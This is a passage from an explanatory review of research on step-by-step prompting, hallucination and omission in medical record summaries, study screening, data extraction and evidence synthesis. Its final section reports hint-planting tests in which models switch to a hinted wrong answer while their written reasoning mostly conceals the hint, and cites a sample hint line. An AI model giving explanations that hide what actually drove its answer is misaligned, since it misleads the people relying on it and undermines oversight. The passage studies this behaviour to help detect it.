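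Step-by-step prompting reduced performance less when either score was high. This supports telling the model to work from the supplied text, although performance with plain prompts also rose, so some of these records were probably just easier. Neither score can replace a check by a person. A trace that left out nausea and kept jaundice would get the same scores as the one above, and "no liver injury" contains the same concept as "liver injury".

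Numbers, units and abbreviations (such as "plt" for platelet count and "pft" for pulmonary function test) were more common in traces that led to wrong answers. Wu and colleagues had removed every word that also appeared in the patient's record, so the model must have calculated, converted, recalled or invented these numbers rather than copied them. This suggests that a quick way to check an evidence summary is to search the trial reports for every number in it. Some missing numbers will be legitimate, such as the combined estimate of 1.4 fewer migraine days, but someone should be able to reproduce the calculation.

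Finally, they counted errors in the traces for three difficult tasks, one on predicting death in hospital and two on diagnosis. As the judge, OpenAI's o3 marked a response as containing a hallucination if any claim was medically false or lacked support in the record.

| Error | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5 72B | Llama 3.3 70B | Me-LLaMA 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 7.7% | 23.1% | 25.4% | 27.5% |
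| Omission | 1.7% | 1.7% | 3.0% | 87.8% |
| Incomplete reasoning | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 96.8% |

A clinician reviewed a random subset of 200 and agreed with about 97% of the hallucinations that o3 had flagged. False alarms are therefore unlikely to be a big problem, but the agreement rate doesn't measure how many hallucinations o3 missed, so the true rates could be higher. The clinician also saw cases where a model treated a condition from the patient's past as current, one of the timing mistakes that Kim and colleagues' physicians found.

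*Enhancing Large Language Models for Improved Accuracy and Safety* found hallucinations in 35.3% of GPT-4's reasoning on medical questions and 56.3% of the older GPT-3.5's. A system called Med-RISE lowered these rates to 22.5% and 38.6%. The rates show that reasoning steps give a model more places to make an unsupported claim, but they can't show whether step-by-step prompting increases hallucination, because a plain answer contains no reasoning to check.

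### Why both results can hold

The studies differ in several ways, and each difference could explain part of the disagreement.

| | Kim and colleagues | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 11 | 95 |
| Material | Exam-style questions and details of papers | Patient records, case reports and consultations |
| Main measure | Right answers on hallucination tests | Accuracy, extraction scores and word overlap |
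| What the percentage counts | Comparisons with a significant improvement | Models with a lower average score |

The test material seems the most likely reason for the results. An exam question usually describes a patient in a few sentences, and the hard part is working out what the details imply. With a health record, which can be long and disorganised, the hard part may be finding the one line that answers the question. Writing out intermediate steps can help a model reason, but copying a dose from a record involves no such steps, and writing several paragraphs first gives the model more chances to change the dose.

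This fits the early experiments on chain-of-thought prompting, which helped most on problems with several steps and little or not at all on single-step ones. It also fits the test on hospital discharge summaries described earlier, in which asking for evidence first slightly lowered accuracy for four of the five models.

Some of the evidence fits this pattern less well. Med-HALT's memory tests require little inference, yet the share of comparisons showing gains, 86.4%, is too high to come from the reasoning tests alone, unless the comparisons left out most of the memory tests. Wu and colleagues' tasks included diagnosis, which does require inference, and their averages don't separate it from simple extraction. They also cite earlier studies in which chain-of-thought prompting did not consistently help general models with medical questions. It is therefore safer to say that the steps help more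 when the difficulty lies in inference than to say that they help with exams and hurt with records.

The difference in measures explains less than it seems to. Med-HALT's exam-style tests and Wu and colleagues' classification tasks both test whether a model chooses the right answer. Word overlap is a weaker measure and could penalise a correct answer in unusual words, but it applies only to questions and summaries. If a quarter of the 87 tasks used it, scores on those tasks would have had to fall by an average of 14 points, with all others unchanged, for word overlap alone to account for GPT-4o's loss of 3.5 points.

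Part of the loss may come from answers that the scoring programs couldn't read. Each task required a particular output format, which a model can easily break after a long analysis. In the analysis of medical concepts, Wu and colleagues kept only models that gave valid responses more than 90% of the time under step-by-step prompting, which implies that some models did not. In their results, Microsoft's Phi-4 averaged about 36 with the plain prompt, whereas Phi-4-reasoning, a version trained to reason, averaged about 10. The training is unlikely to have removed most of the model's ability to read a health record, so many of its answers probably broke the format or never reached a conclusion.

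Formatting errors would still matter to someone who feeds a model's output into another program. But a person reading the summaries could use a correct answer even if it was in the wrong format, so their loss could be smaller than the one Wu and colleagues measured.

### Reasoning models

A reasoning model can reason before answering even when given a plain prompt. Wu and colleagues tested several of Alibaba's Qwen3 models with their optional "thinking" mode on and off, so the scores can be used to test what difference this makes. The table gives the average scores for the five largest of these models. Where the published table lacks a plain-prompt score, the figure here is calculated from the step-by-step score and the reported change.

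| Model | Thinking off, plain prompt | Thinking off, step by step | Thinking on, plain prompt | Thinking on, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 39.2 | 38.0 | 41.6 | 40.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | 39.3 | 32.8 | 41.0 | 34.5 |
| Qwen3 30B | 36.2 | 36.9 | 40.9 | 39.4 |
| Qwen3 14B | 36.8 | 34.6 | 40.2 | 37.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 33.9 | 33.3 | 40.0 | 37.1 |

With the plain prompt, turning on thinking mode raised the score of every model in the table by 1.7 to 6.1 points. Asking for visible steps as well then lowered the scores by 1.5 to 6.5 points. Three smaller Qwen3 models also did better with thinking on, but only the one with 1.7 billion parameters improved further when also asked for steps.

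This changes how to read the study's title, because reasoning before the answer helped these models understand clinical text. Asking for a detailed analysis in the answer itself lowered their scores. It isn't clear why the two differ. Training may have made the built-in reasoning trace better at catching mistakes, or the second analysis may lead a model to change a correct answer to a wrong one. Format errors could also have caused some of the loss, especially for the 32B model, whose score fell by about the same amount in both modes.

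Kim and colleagues found, however, that chain-of-thought prompting raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro, also a reasoning model, by almost ten points. This may be because a plain multiple-choice prompt leads a model to pick an option, while a request for reasoning allows it to identify the question as nonsensical. That difference would matter a great deal on Med-HALT's fake questions and very little for extracting a dose from a record.

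Built-in reasoning does not guarantee a low rate of hallucination. Wang, De Ornelas and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting patient safety surveillance in radiation oncology*, gave four models descriptions of 19 radiotherapy incidents and asked what had caused each one. Their prompt, like the three-step prompt, prescribed a sequence of steps. The model had to put the events in order, ask "why" three times, identify the conditions that led to the incident, and state the causes. It then listed lessons and recommended actions.

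Two medical physicists rated each report without knowing which model had written it. They recorded a hallucination if the report contained anything fabricated, irrelevant or inaccurate that the incident description did not support.

| Model | Ratings that recorded a hallucination | Similarity to the expert report (0 to 1) | Identified causes judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11% | 0.80 | 92% |
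| Grok 3 | 29% | 0.80 | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 32% | 0.83 | 88% |
| o3 | 61% | 0.79 | 77% |

The lowest and highest rates both came from reasoning models, and GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, fell in between. The choice of model therefore mattered much more here than whether it had built-in reasoning. An automatic comparison with the expert reports would not have shown this, because Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 had almost the same similarity score.

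The exact rates are uncertain, since 19 incidents is a small sample. If Gemini 2.5 Pro had hallucinated in 2 of 19 reports, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 33%. About a fifth of the time, the two physicists also disagreed about whether a report contained a hallucination. Still, the gap between o3 and each of the other models was statistically significant. Most hallucinations were minor, typically an explanatory detail that the description did not justify, and they rarely changed the recommended actions.

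Wang and colleagues suggest that their structured prompt worked as a form of chain of thought and improved the results. Their evidence is a single incident, on which they also tried a simpler prompt that asked for an analysis without listing the steps. The model identified more specific causes with the structured prompt, including a gap in staff training about movement of the small bowel. Wang and colleagues report no hallucination rate for the simpler prompt, so we can't tell from the study whether the structure made hallucinations more or less common.

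One of the 19 incidents shows how a required step can lead to an unsupported claim. The incident was a routine alert during treatment, with no harm to the patient and no failure in the workflow. One model gave no analysis of causes, and the physicists agreed that this was the right interpretation. The other three models explained the causes of a failure that had not happened. The first model still failed every measure in the study, because the scoring depended on there being causes to find.

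The request for risks and limitations in step 2 of the three-step prompt creates the same pressure. If a trial report mentions no harms, a model may fill the gap with side effects common to that type of drug. Scorers should therefore count "not reported" as correct when the information is missing from the report.

All these comparisons used models from 2025 or earlier, including the radiation oncology study, which came out in September 2026. Newer models make fewer mistakes on many tasks, but not all. *New Model, Old Risks* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-5 on 500 emergency cases, varying only the patient's social or demographic description. The model's decisions changed with the description at least as much as GPT-4o's had. The gains and losses from step-by-step prompting could easily differ in size for models released in 2026, and they could also reverse.

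### Which tasks favour written steps

The results support a simple rule. Ask for written steps when the answer depends on putting several facts together, and ask for just the answer and its source when the task is to find or copy a fact. No study has tested this rule directly on evidence summaries, and the tests in the next section come closer to that task. For the migraine trials, it would work like this:

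| Task | What to request | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Find the age range in trial B | The age range and the sentence that contains it | There is nothing to work out |
| List the serious harms in all three trials | A table with a copied sentence for each harm | The main danger is an omission, which extra reasoning doesn't fix |
| Decide whether trials A and B conflict | The two intervals, then a comparison, then a conclusion | The answer depends on both results |
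| Decide whether the drug caused the liver events in trial C | The study design, then what it can show about causes, then a conclusion | Models often make mistakes about causes |

Copying a sentence before filling in a table makes the model write more text before its answer, as does the "detailed analysis" in Wu and colleagues' prompt. But every copied word should already be in the trial report, so the model is less likely to introduce new numbers.

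With a reasoning model, it makes sense to start without a general instruction to think step by step. The prompt can still list what the answer must contain, such as the age range, the interval and the harms. If the model then gets a comparison wrong, for instance by reporting that trial B contradicts trial A, it is worth trying written steps for that comparison. The extraction table can stay as it is.

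## Results in evidence reviews and other high-stakes summaries

Most of the evidence on when chain-of-thought prompting helps comes from exam questions and patient records. Systematic reviews involve both finding facts and combining them. Researchers have tested structured prompts to screen studies, extract data and draw conclusions, but few counted unsupported claims.

### Screening studies

A screening mistake can cause an omission before the summary is started. If a model rejects trial C because the trial has no placebo group, step 1 will not include the two liver events. Reviewers therefore care most about recall, the share of relevant studies that screening keeps.

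An early result strongly favoured written steps. Cao, Sang and colleagues (2024), in *Prompting is all you need*, had a version of GPT-4 screen 400 abstracts from one review. With a plain prompt, it kept only 30% of the relevant ones. Step-by-step reasoning helped a lot, but the model structured its reasoning inconsistently, so they told it to reason through the review's own inclusion and exclusion criteria, a method they call Framework Chain-of-Thought. For trial C, the model might write that the patients have migraine and take the drug, as the criteria require, but that there is no placebo group. A person could then see which criterion led to the rejection.

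| Prompt | Relevant abstracts kept | Irrelevant abstracts rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 30% | 100% |
| Plain, with worked examples | 56% | 100% |
| Step by step | 74.5% | 98% |
| Reasoning through the criteria | 86.5% | 96% |
| The same, plus the review's aims and advice about abstracts | 94.5% | 94% |

Some of the improvement comes from other changes to the prompt. Before trying step-by-step reasoning, the team reworded the prompt to favour inclusion, which raised recall by 6.5 points. The prompt in the last row adds the review's aims, a reminder that abstracts leave things out, and a statement that including relevant articles is important.

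They then used the final prompt on ten reviews, changing only the aims and criteria. Average recall was 97.0%, compared with 53.4% for a plain prompt. Accuracy was about the same (88.4% against 89.8%), because the new prompt also let in more irrelevant studies. In screening, the higher recall is usually worth the extra irrelevant studies, since a person can still reject them later. The prompt worked less well with GPT-4o, which kept only 79.5% of the relevant studies among the original 400 abstracts.

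Later tests found much smaller gains. Han, Mathrani and Susnjak (2025), in *Evaluating Prompting Strategies and Large Language Models in Systematic Literature Review Screening*, gave six models 1,376 papers, of which 491 were relevant. The review was about automating reviews, so the material was not biomedical. These approximate counts follow from the average recall and precision (the share of kept papers that were relevant):

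| Prompt | Relevant papers missed | Irrelevant papers kept |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 14 | 95 |
| Step by step | 18 | 80 |
| Worked examples | 23 | 67 |
| Step by step, with worked examples | 34 | 50 |
| Step by step, then self-critique | 27 | 152 |

In this study the steps made the models slightly stricter, whereas in the earlier study they made GPT-4 keep more papers. The plain prompt already included the review's criteria and missed only 3% of relevant papers, so recall had little room to improve. Self-critique did worse than the plain prompt on both counts.

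Zabaleta and Lin (2026), in *SciLitBench*, come closer to separating the effect of the criteria from the effect of the steps. They tested 22 open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, on another review of review automation. Their main score is

$$F_2 = \frac{5 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{4 \cdot \text{precision} + \text{recall}},$$

which gives recall more weight than precision. A model that keeps every relevant paper, along with an equal number of irrelevant ones, scores 0.83. A model that keeps only half of the relevant papers, and nothing else, scores 0.56.

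In abstract screening, asking the model explicitly whether a paper met the inclusion criteria raised the average score by 17.0% over a generic question. Also requiring it to reason about exclusion brought the total gain to 28.8%. In full-paper screening, having the model reason through the criteria raised the score only from 0.681 to 0.708. Worked examples helped more if they included a researcher's quotation from the paper and a short justification (0.633, compared with 0.551 for examples with the decision alone). The highest single score on full papers, 0.981, came from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B with an unstructured prompt and no examples.

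The criteria therefore seem to matter more than the instruction to reason. In *Prompt engineering of large language models for paper screening in medical meta-analyses*, Adam, Abosabie and colleagues (2026) tried 515 prompts on four medical reviews. Including the selection criteria raised the F1 score, which weights precision and recall equally, by 8 percentage points. However, shorter prompts with less information about the review had better recall. A reviewer who mainly worries about missing trial C might reasonably choose a shorter prompt and accept the extra reading.

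### Extracting data

Extraction is the part of a review most like step 1 of the three-step prompt. In *Towards Automating Articles Screening Processes Using Chain-of-Thought Large Language Models*, Arpini, Cesarini and Lotano (2026) built a system that writes one sentence each on a study's patients, intervention and outcome. It divides the paper into sections and estimates how many distinct ideas each section contains. For dense sections, the prompt instructs the model to reason step by step in detail. For simple ones, it encourages a quick reading and allows the model to mark the information as missing. The model answers several times, and the system discards malformed answers before combining the rest.

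Twelve researchers rated the results for 16 papers on a scale from 1 to 5. Factual accuracy averaged above 4 for patients and interventions, but mostly between 3 and 4 for outcomes. Completeness ratings for outcomes ranged from 1 to 5. The weakness on outcomes is worrying for evidence synthesis, because the 1.8 fewer migraine days and the liver events would be reported as outcomes.

In Arpini and colleagues' test on 100 papers, the smallest model's average recall was above 0.91 on an automatic measure of similarity in meaning. Even poor matches rarely score below 0.8 on this measure, so the result is less impressive than it sounds. The study did not compare the system with a plain prompt, so it can't show how much the reasoning contributed.

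Studies that include a direct prompt as a baseline give mixed results. Lu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Can Generative AI Automate Data Extraction for Meta-Analysis?*, tested six open-weight models on 90 papers about growing two crops together. They compared a single direct prompt with a staged workflow and a multi-agent system. In the staged workflow, the model labelled the relevant passages and then built the records from them. In the multi-agent system, several copies of a model planned the work, used tools to find evidence, and refined the records.

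The direct prompt did best overall, averaging 0.577 out of 1 on a score that combined the correctness of the values with penalties for unsupported entries and omissions. Failed runs probably explain some of the difference. Across the six models, the direct prompt produced a usable set of records in 423 of 540 attempts, compared with 396 for the staged workflow and 350 for the agents. Lu and colleagues also saw errors accumulate when they tried agent designs with repeated reasoning.

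This result challenges the advice to copy a sentence before restating it, because the staged workflow did something similar. But a second stage that relies on labelled passages can easily lose whatever the first stage failed to label, whereas with the three-step prompt the full trial reports remain in the model's context throughout.

Two systems for extracting data from medical studies did slightly better than a single prompt. *EviSearch* (2026) describes one that fills in 133 columns for each trial of treatments for a type of prostate cancer. The full system was 91.7% accurate, compared with 89.0% for a single prompt. One of its two extraction agents scored 92.3% alone, so combining them did not improve on its accuracy. More usefully, a second reading of the cited page reproduced 98.9% of the values. When people reviewed 15.6% of the entries, accuracy rose to 95.2%.

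*ReviewPilot* (2026) reports a similar pattern. The multi-agent system's F1 was only 1.5 to 1.7 points higher than a single prompt's. But it gave a correct value with an excerpt that appeared in the paper 70% to 71% of the time, compared with 53% to 56% for the single prompt. AgentSLR, another multi-agent system, had a lower F1 than the single prompt, so dividing the work among agents does not always improve results.

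The largest difference comes from a single example in *Systematic Literature Reviews With Two Multi-Agentic Systems And Human-In-The-Loop* (2026). When Gemini 3.1 Pro extracted results for 12 patient subgroups from one cancer trial in a single attempt, eight rows contained an error and two were missing. A multi-agent system using the same model got all 12 right. This is only one trial, presented to illustrate how single prompts fail, so it is weak evidence of the average difference.

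Accuracy depends much more on what the model has to extract. Zabaleta and Lin's best models got the publication year right 97% of the time, but no model recovered more than 30% of the evaluation results or 25% of the limitations that researchers had recorded. Up to 82% of the limitations that some models listed were supported, but they achieved this by listing only a few. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM) and scoping review* (2025), a longer set of instructions raised accuracy on citation details from 83.3% to 100%, but accuracy on key findings rose only from 9.6% to 15.8%.

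The figure for limitations matters for step 2 because a model's list may omit most of the limitations in the paper, even if every one it includes is genuine. The same study tested three commercial models only on the simpler fields, so they might do better on limitations. An automatic judge scored the limitations after being calibrated against human decisions.

### Checking claims and drug hypotheses

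Instead of writing a summary, a model can check whether a study supports a claim. Liang and Sonntag (2025), in *Advancing Biomedical Claim Verification by Using Large Language Models*, propose a prompt with four steps. Applied to the second sentence of the bad migraine summary, it would work like this:

1. Understand the claim. It asserts that trial B found a clear reduction in migraine days.
2. Analyse the evidence. The difference from placebo was 0.4 days, with an interval from −1.0 to 1.8.
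3. Draw an intermediate conclusion. The interval includes zero, so the trial did not show a clear reduction.
4. Decide whether the evidence supports the claim. It does not.

Liang and Sonntag analysed how each step of the method contributes on biomedical benchmarks and found that the first three play distinct, complementary roles. Checking a claim fits the earlier rule fairly well, because it usually means combining a statement with a result and working out what follows. The method would help with the self-check in step 2 but, like chain-of-verification, only for claims already in the summary.

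Checking a drug hypothesis is a looser task, since the model has to decide whether the literature makes a new use for an existing drug plausible. *Accelerating Drug Repurposing with AI* compares ten prompting strategies on GPT-4o, Claude 3, Gemini 2 and a DeepSeek model, then tests the best prompts and models on 30 cases based on biological pathways and 10 benchmark cases. Structured prompts improved accuracy, and GPT-4o and DeepSeek were the most reliable.

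Accuracy and precision were significantly higher on the benchmark cases than on the pathway cases, while recall was about the same. The lower precision means that more of the hypotheses the models accepted in the pathway cases were wrong. The benchmark cases may be better known, so the models could have drawn on answers in their training data. If so, scores on familiar drugs would overstate how useful the prompts are for finding new uses.

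### Drawing a conclusion from several studies

*Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* introduces MedEvidence, the benchmark that most closely tests the final judgement in a review. Its 284 questions come from 100 Cochrane reviews. For each question, a model receives the studies the reviewers used, as full texts where freely available and otherwise as abstracts. The model must decide whether an outcome is higher, lower or no different with a treatment, or whether the effect is uncertain or the data are insufficient.

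The basic prompt asked for a rationale before the answer and told the model to think step by step. The best of the 24 models, DeepSeek V3, matched the reviewers 62.4% of the time (95% interval 56.4% to 68.5%). Five models also answered without the step-by-step instruction:

| Model | Step by step | Without steps |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 62.4% | 60.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, trained to reason | 58.0% | 57.6% |
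| GPT-4.1 mini | 56.4% | 56.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 52.8% | 51.2% |
| Llama 3.0 70B | 36.8% | 36.0% |

None of the differences was significant. The largest, for DeepSeek V3, was five or six questions. The steps did no harm here, but they did not produce gains close to those in the early screening study.

A second prompt is closer to the three-step prompt. It told the model to act as the author of a Cochrane review. For each study, the model stated the design, graded the level of evidence using a supplied table, described the patients, and summarised the main findings. It then answered the question from those summaries. Accuracy rose for the five weakest models but fell for several of the strongest, with DeepSeek V3 dropping by nearly 20%.

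It isn't clear what caused the drop. The model gave its final answer from its own summaries, so it couldn't check details they omitted. The grading table may also have led it to focus on the type of study rather than the results. A prompt that keeps the original reports available might avoid the first problem. Still, this is the best available evidence that summarising and grading studies can make a strong model's conclusions worse, even though the process looks careful.

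Built-in reasoning did not reliably help either. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, did worse than the non-reasoning DeepSeek V3, but the version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to reason did better than the version without that training. Performance improved greatly with model size up to about 70 billion parameters, and only slightly beyond that. Models with extra medical training did no better than the general models they came from, and usually did worse.

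Models most commonly had difficulty with uncertainty. They did best when the reviewers had found a higher or lower effect, and worst when the reviewers had called the effect uncertain, often answering "no difference" instead. A model could easily make this mistake with Trial B by misreading its wide interval as showing no difference.

Models also agreed with the reviewers less often when the evidence was weak or when individual studies conflicted with the reviewers' conclusion. DeepSeek V3 was right 92% of the time when every study supported the reviewers' answer and 41% when none did. The researchers conclude that models lack scepticism towards weak studies, and report the same pattern with the grading prompt.

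The gap between 92% and 41% is probably too wide to be a fair measure of scepticism. To decide whether a study pointed to the right answer, the researchers asked DeepSeek V3 to answer from that study alone. If the model could answer a question correctly from each study separately, it was therefore likely to answer it correctly from all of them together. The link with the reviewers' own certainty ratings does not have this problem. Conflict between studies can't explain all the errors, because no model reached 60% even on questions with only one source.

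These models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence of how often current models would match a review. The result on uncertain effects is easier to use because it shows readers which answer to check. If a summary reports "no difference", they should look at the interval before accepting it.

### Summaries of patient records and treatment advice

*MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for research on medical summaries, cites a review in which hallucination rates ranged from 1.47% to 61.6%. The rates may differ partly because some researchers count wrong sentences while others count summaries with at least one error. Only 2 of the 30 studies in the review tested a system on data from an independent institution or population.

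*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) offers a more useful way to study prompt changes than comparing error rates across papers. It classifies the errors in the summaries, compares successive versions of the system that writes them, and assesses the harm the errors could cause. Assessing harm matters because a new prompt can reduce the total number of errors and still make a summary more dangerous, for example by correcting five awkward descriptions of the placebo but omitting the liver events.

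Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) describes an evaluation of a hospital tool outside a prompt experiment. Bodanki, Capone and colleagues evaluated Epic IP Insights, which summarises patient records, in a system of seven hospitals. They divided 671 summaries into 40,452 facts, and an automated detector flagged 11.79% as hallucinations. In a separate validation set of 295 facts, the detector disagreed with physicians about 3% of the time. If it was wrong equally often on the 40,452 facts, the true hallucination rate could be from about 9% to 15%.

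On average, the tool used only 5.8% of a patient's available notes. Yesil Science calls this cherry-picking, which may be too harsh, because many of the notes can repeat the same information. But instructing the model to list risks cannot recover a fact from a note it never received. When the researchers generated 385 of the summaries a second time, only 37.9% of the pairs had the same meaning. Comparing two prompts therefore requires running each more than once, because random variation could otherwise look like the effect of the prompt.

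The evidence is more favourable for stroke treatment advice. *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* compares six models working alone with a system that divides the same kind of task among several agents that reason in a structured way. The agents had a lower average hallucination rate (20.6% against 33.6%) and a lower omission rate (24.5% against 38.5%). The reduction in both is encouraging because a prompt can easily reduce one by increasing the other. However, the comparison doesn't show whether a single prompt with several steps would do as well, and a hallucination rate of 20.6% is still high for emergency advice.

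### News timelines

Outside medicine, Lyu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *NTS-CoT*, studied timelines that models wrote from news articles. In an initial sample of summaries, volunteers found unfaithful content in 28.6% of those covering a single article and omissions in 23.7% of those combining several reports of an event.

Their method uses different steps for the two problems. For a single article, the model first answers five questions about the event, the people or organisations involved, the place, the date and the result. It then writes the summary using both its answers and the original article. To combine articles, it lists how their events caused one another and uses the list to fill gaps in a draft.

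Human judges preferred the new timelines to those of an earlier language-model system in 67.74% of cases for faithfulness and 54.38% for completeness. This suggests that the steps helped more with accuracy than with omissions, although the systems also selected dates differently. These preferences don't measure how many errors remain, since a judge can prefer a timeline with two invented details to one with five.

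The first part of the method would transfer easily to evidence synthesis, because the five questions serve much the same purpose as the columns for population, intervention, comparator and outcome. The second part could be risky, because a model told to find causal links might supply one that the source doesn't support. A news article may state that a politician travelled for medical treatment, but trial C doesn't establish why two patients had liver events.

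### How well researchers conduct and report these tests

Lai, Sousa-Pinto and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for systematic reviews were reported to perform well*, examined 229 studies that tested language models on parts of a systematic review, covering 440 tasks in total. The studies scored an average of 0.52, on a scale from 0 to 1, for how completely they reported their methods. The average was only 0.30 for details of the model and 0.12 for information about the study protocol. Without those details, other researchers may be unable to repeat a test or tell whether the team changed its plans after seeing results.

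The most serious gap is in how researchers choose their prompts. If they try several prompts on the same questions and report the best score, part of that score is luck. They can avoid this by setting aside questions for a final test before they start improving the prompt. Lai and colleagues found no report of this safeguard for 99.8% of tasks, or all but about one of 440.

A simple example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that ten prompts are equally good, each with a true accuracy of 70%, and that researchers test each one on 40 questions. If the errors are independent, the best score will on average be about

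$$0.70 + 1.54\sqrt{\frac{0.70 \times 0.30}{40}} \approx 0.81.$$

The highest of ten random values from a normal distribution lies, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The winning prompt therefore appears 11 points better than it is. In practice, prompts tend to fail on some of the same questions, which makes the exaggeration smaller.

The problem affects some of the screening studies more than others. Cao and colleagues developed their prompt on one set of abstracts, checked it on a separate set, and then applied it to other reviews, so luck is unlikely to explain their gain in recall. Adam and colleagues chose reviews published after the models' training cutoffs, so the models could not have seen them. But they estimated the benefit of their best prompts on the same four reviews they had used to select those prompts. They calculated that the prompts would save more than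 eight weeks of work per review while missing 28% of the relevant studies. The prompts would probably do somewhat worse on a new review.

Missing information in a report does not prove that the researchers skipped a safeguard. Lai and colleagues rated 60.6% of their assessments as low risk, and the studies mostly described their results cautiously. When researchers claimed that a model was ready for practical use on a task, they qualified the claim 93.3% of the time. Gains on new material are still stronger evidence than small improvements on the questions used to write the prompt.

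### Whether anyone has tested the whole three-step prompt

No published trial appears to compare the full three-step prompt with a plain request in biomedical evidence synthesis and count the unsupported claims in each. The closest studies each lack something important:

| Study | Steps | Comparison | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| DrugKLM | Summary, risks and limitations, confidence score | Set points for each type of evidence | Recovery of known treatments and agreement with other data |
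| Kokkas and colleagues | Summary, limitations, rating of the evidence | Human experts, but no plain prompt | Agreement with experts and errors in free-text answers |
| MedEvidence | Study summaries with evidence grades, then an answer | Basic step-by-step prompt | Agreement with Cochrane conclusions |
| Stroke treatment advice | Structured reasoning by several agents | One model working alone | Accuracy, hallucination and omission |
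| Lyu and colleagues | Key facts, then a summary | Simpler prompts and other systems | Overlap with reference timelines, and human preferences |

Adding up the gains from separate steps would not reliably predict their combined effect, because one step can change the effect of another. For example, a list of limitations might make a summary more cautious, but an accurate table in step 1 might already have done so. The MedEvidence result also shows that the combined effect can be negative even when each instruction sounds sensible.

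MedEvidence is public, so researchers could run the three-step prompt on its questions and studies. They would still need people to check the summaries, because the benchmark's automatic score covers only the final choice among five answers. For example, a model could correctly choose "lower" for a question about migraine days even if its summary included an invented trial of 412 patients.

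## When the written reasoning is not how the answer was reached

A model can summarise every study accurately and reach the right conclusion without having used the summary. Suppose the migraine drug belongs to a class that earlier papers found effective, and the model's training data included those papers. Given the three trial reports, the model fills in the table correctly, lists the small size of trial B and the missing placebo group in trial C, and concludes that the drug reduces migraine days in adults aged 18 to 50. The reports support every sentence. But if the model would have written the same conclusion had trial A found more migraine days on the drug, the conclusion came from what it had learned about the drug class in training.

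### Faithful reasoning and source support

Faithful reasoning means a reasoning trace that reflects what determined the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes it as a path that information takes:

$$\text{prompt} \rightarrow \text{trace} \rightarrow \text{answer}$$

In unfaithful reasoning, the model draws its answer directly from the prompt, and the written trace may look plausible without representing how the model reached that answer. The three-step prompt does not prevent this, because the trial reports are still in the model's input when it writes the conclusion.

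Faithful reasoning can still rest on claims that no source supports. This happens when a model invents a trial of 412 patients and bases its conclusion on it. In the drug-class example, the claims are supported but the reasoning is unfaithful. Comparing each sentence with the trial reports would expose the invented trial, but it wouldn't show that the model ignored the real trials when it reached its answer.

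Finding out what determined an answer requires changing the input and checking whether the answer changes. In *Walk the Talk?*, for example, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 to choose between a man and a woman applying for a nursing job, and it preferred the woman in 74% of 100 trials. When they swapped the applicants' genders and changed nothing else, it still preferred the woman 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and personal traits, but never gender.

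### Planting a hint

The most common test has four steps:

1. Ask a question and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer.
3. Find the cases where the model switched to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether the written reasoning in those cases mentions the hint.

Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that chain-of-thought text can rationalise answers that came from superficial cues in the prompt, as *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) recounts. Reasoning models have the same problem. In a 2025 Anthropic test cited in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), the rate at which these models disclosed their reliance on a hint was often below 20%.

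*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint had influenced one of 12 open-weight reasoning models. In 55.4% of cases, the hint appeared in the model's thinking text but not in its visible answer, and in 11.8% it appeared in neither. Someone who read only the visible answers would therefore have missed the hint in about two thirds of cases, compared with about 12% for someone who read both. The three steps are part of the visible answer, so it is worth reading a reasoning model's thinking text too, if the provider shows it.

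In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) gave three commercial models 100 medical licensing exam questions from the MedQA dataset. They added a line pointing to a wrong answer, such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B."

| Model | Chose the wrong hinted option | Fall in accuracy | Explanations that mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 74% | 65 points | Almost none |
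| Claude 4.1 Opus | 80% | 69 points | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 74 points | Almost none |

Claude was the most likely to acknowledge the hint but followed it about as often as the other models. These rates probably overstate the effect of subtler cues, because a model trained to follow instructions may treat such a direct statement as information from the user. When option B was the correct answer in every worked example, the models wrongly chose B only 1% or 2% of the time.

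Ji, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *MedOmni-45°*, used seven kinds of hint on 1,804 medical questions and found that models differed widely in acknowledging the hints. Alibaba's QwQ-32B scored up to 84% for acknowledgement, and GPT-4o only 20% to 30%. Hints that referred to an answer the model had supposedly given earlier rarely changed the final answer, and acknowledgement of them was below 10% on average.

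A request for an evidence summary can unintentionally contain a hint. For example, "Summarise the evidence that this drug prevents migraine" suggests that the drug works. A more neutral request is "Summarise what these trials found about migraine days." A prompt writer can run both versions on the same reports and compare the conclusions.

A model's failure to mention a hint is weaker evidence of unfaithful reasoning than it may seem. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that a trace can be incomplete without being false, because it compresses a large computation into a few sentences. In some models, more than half of the traces that failed the hint test counted as faithful under other tests. Models also mentioned the hint more often when allowed more text, up to 90% of the time in some settings. A short list of limitations could therefore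 omit an influence simply because the list is short.

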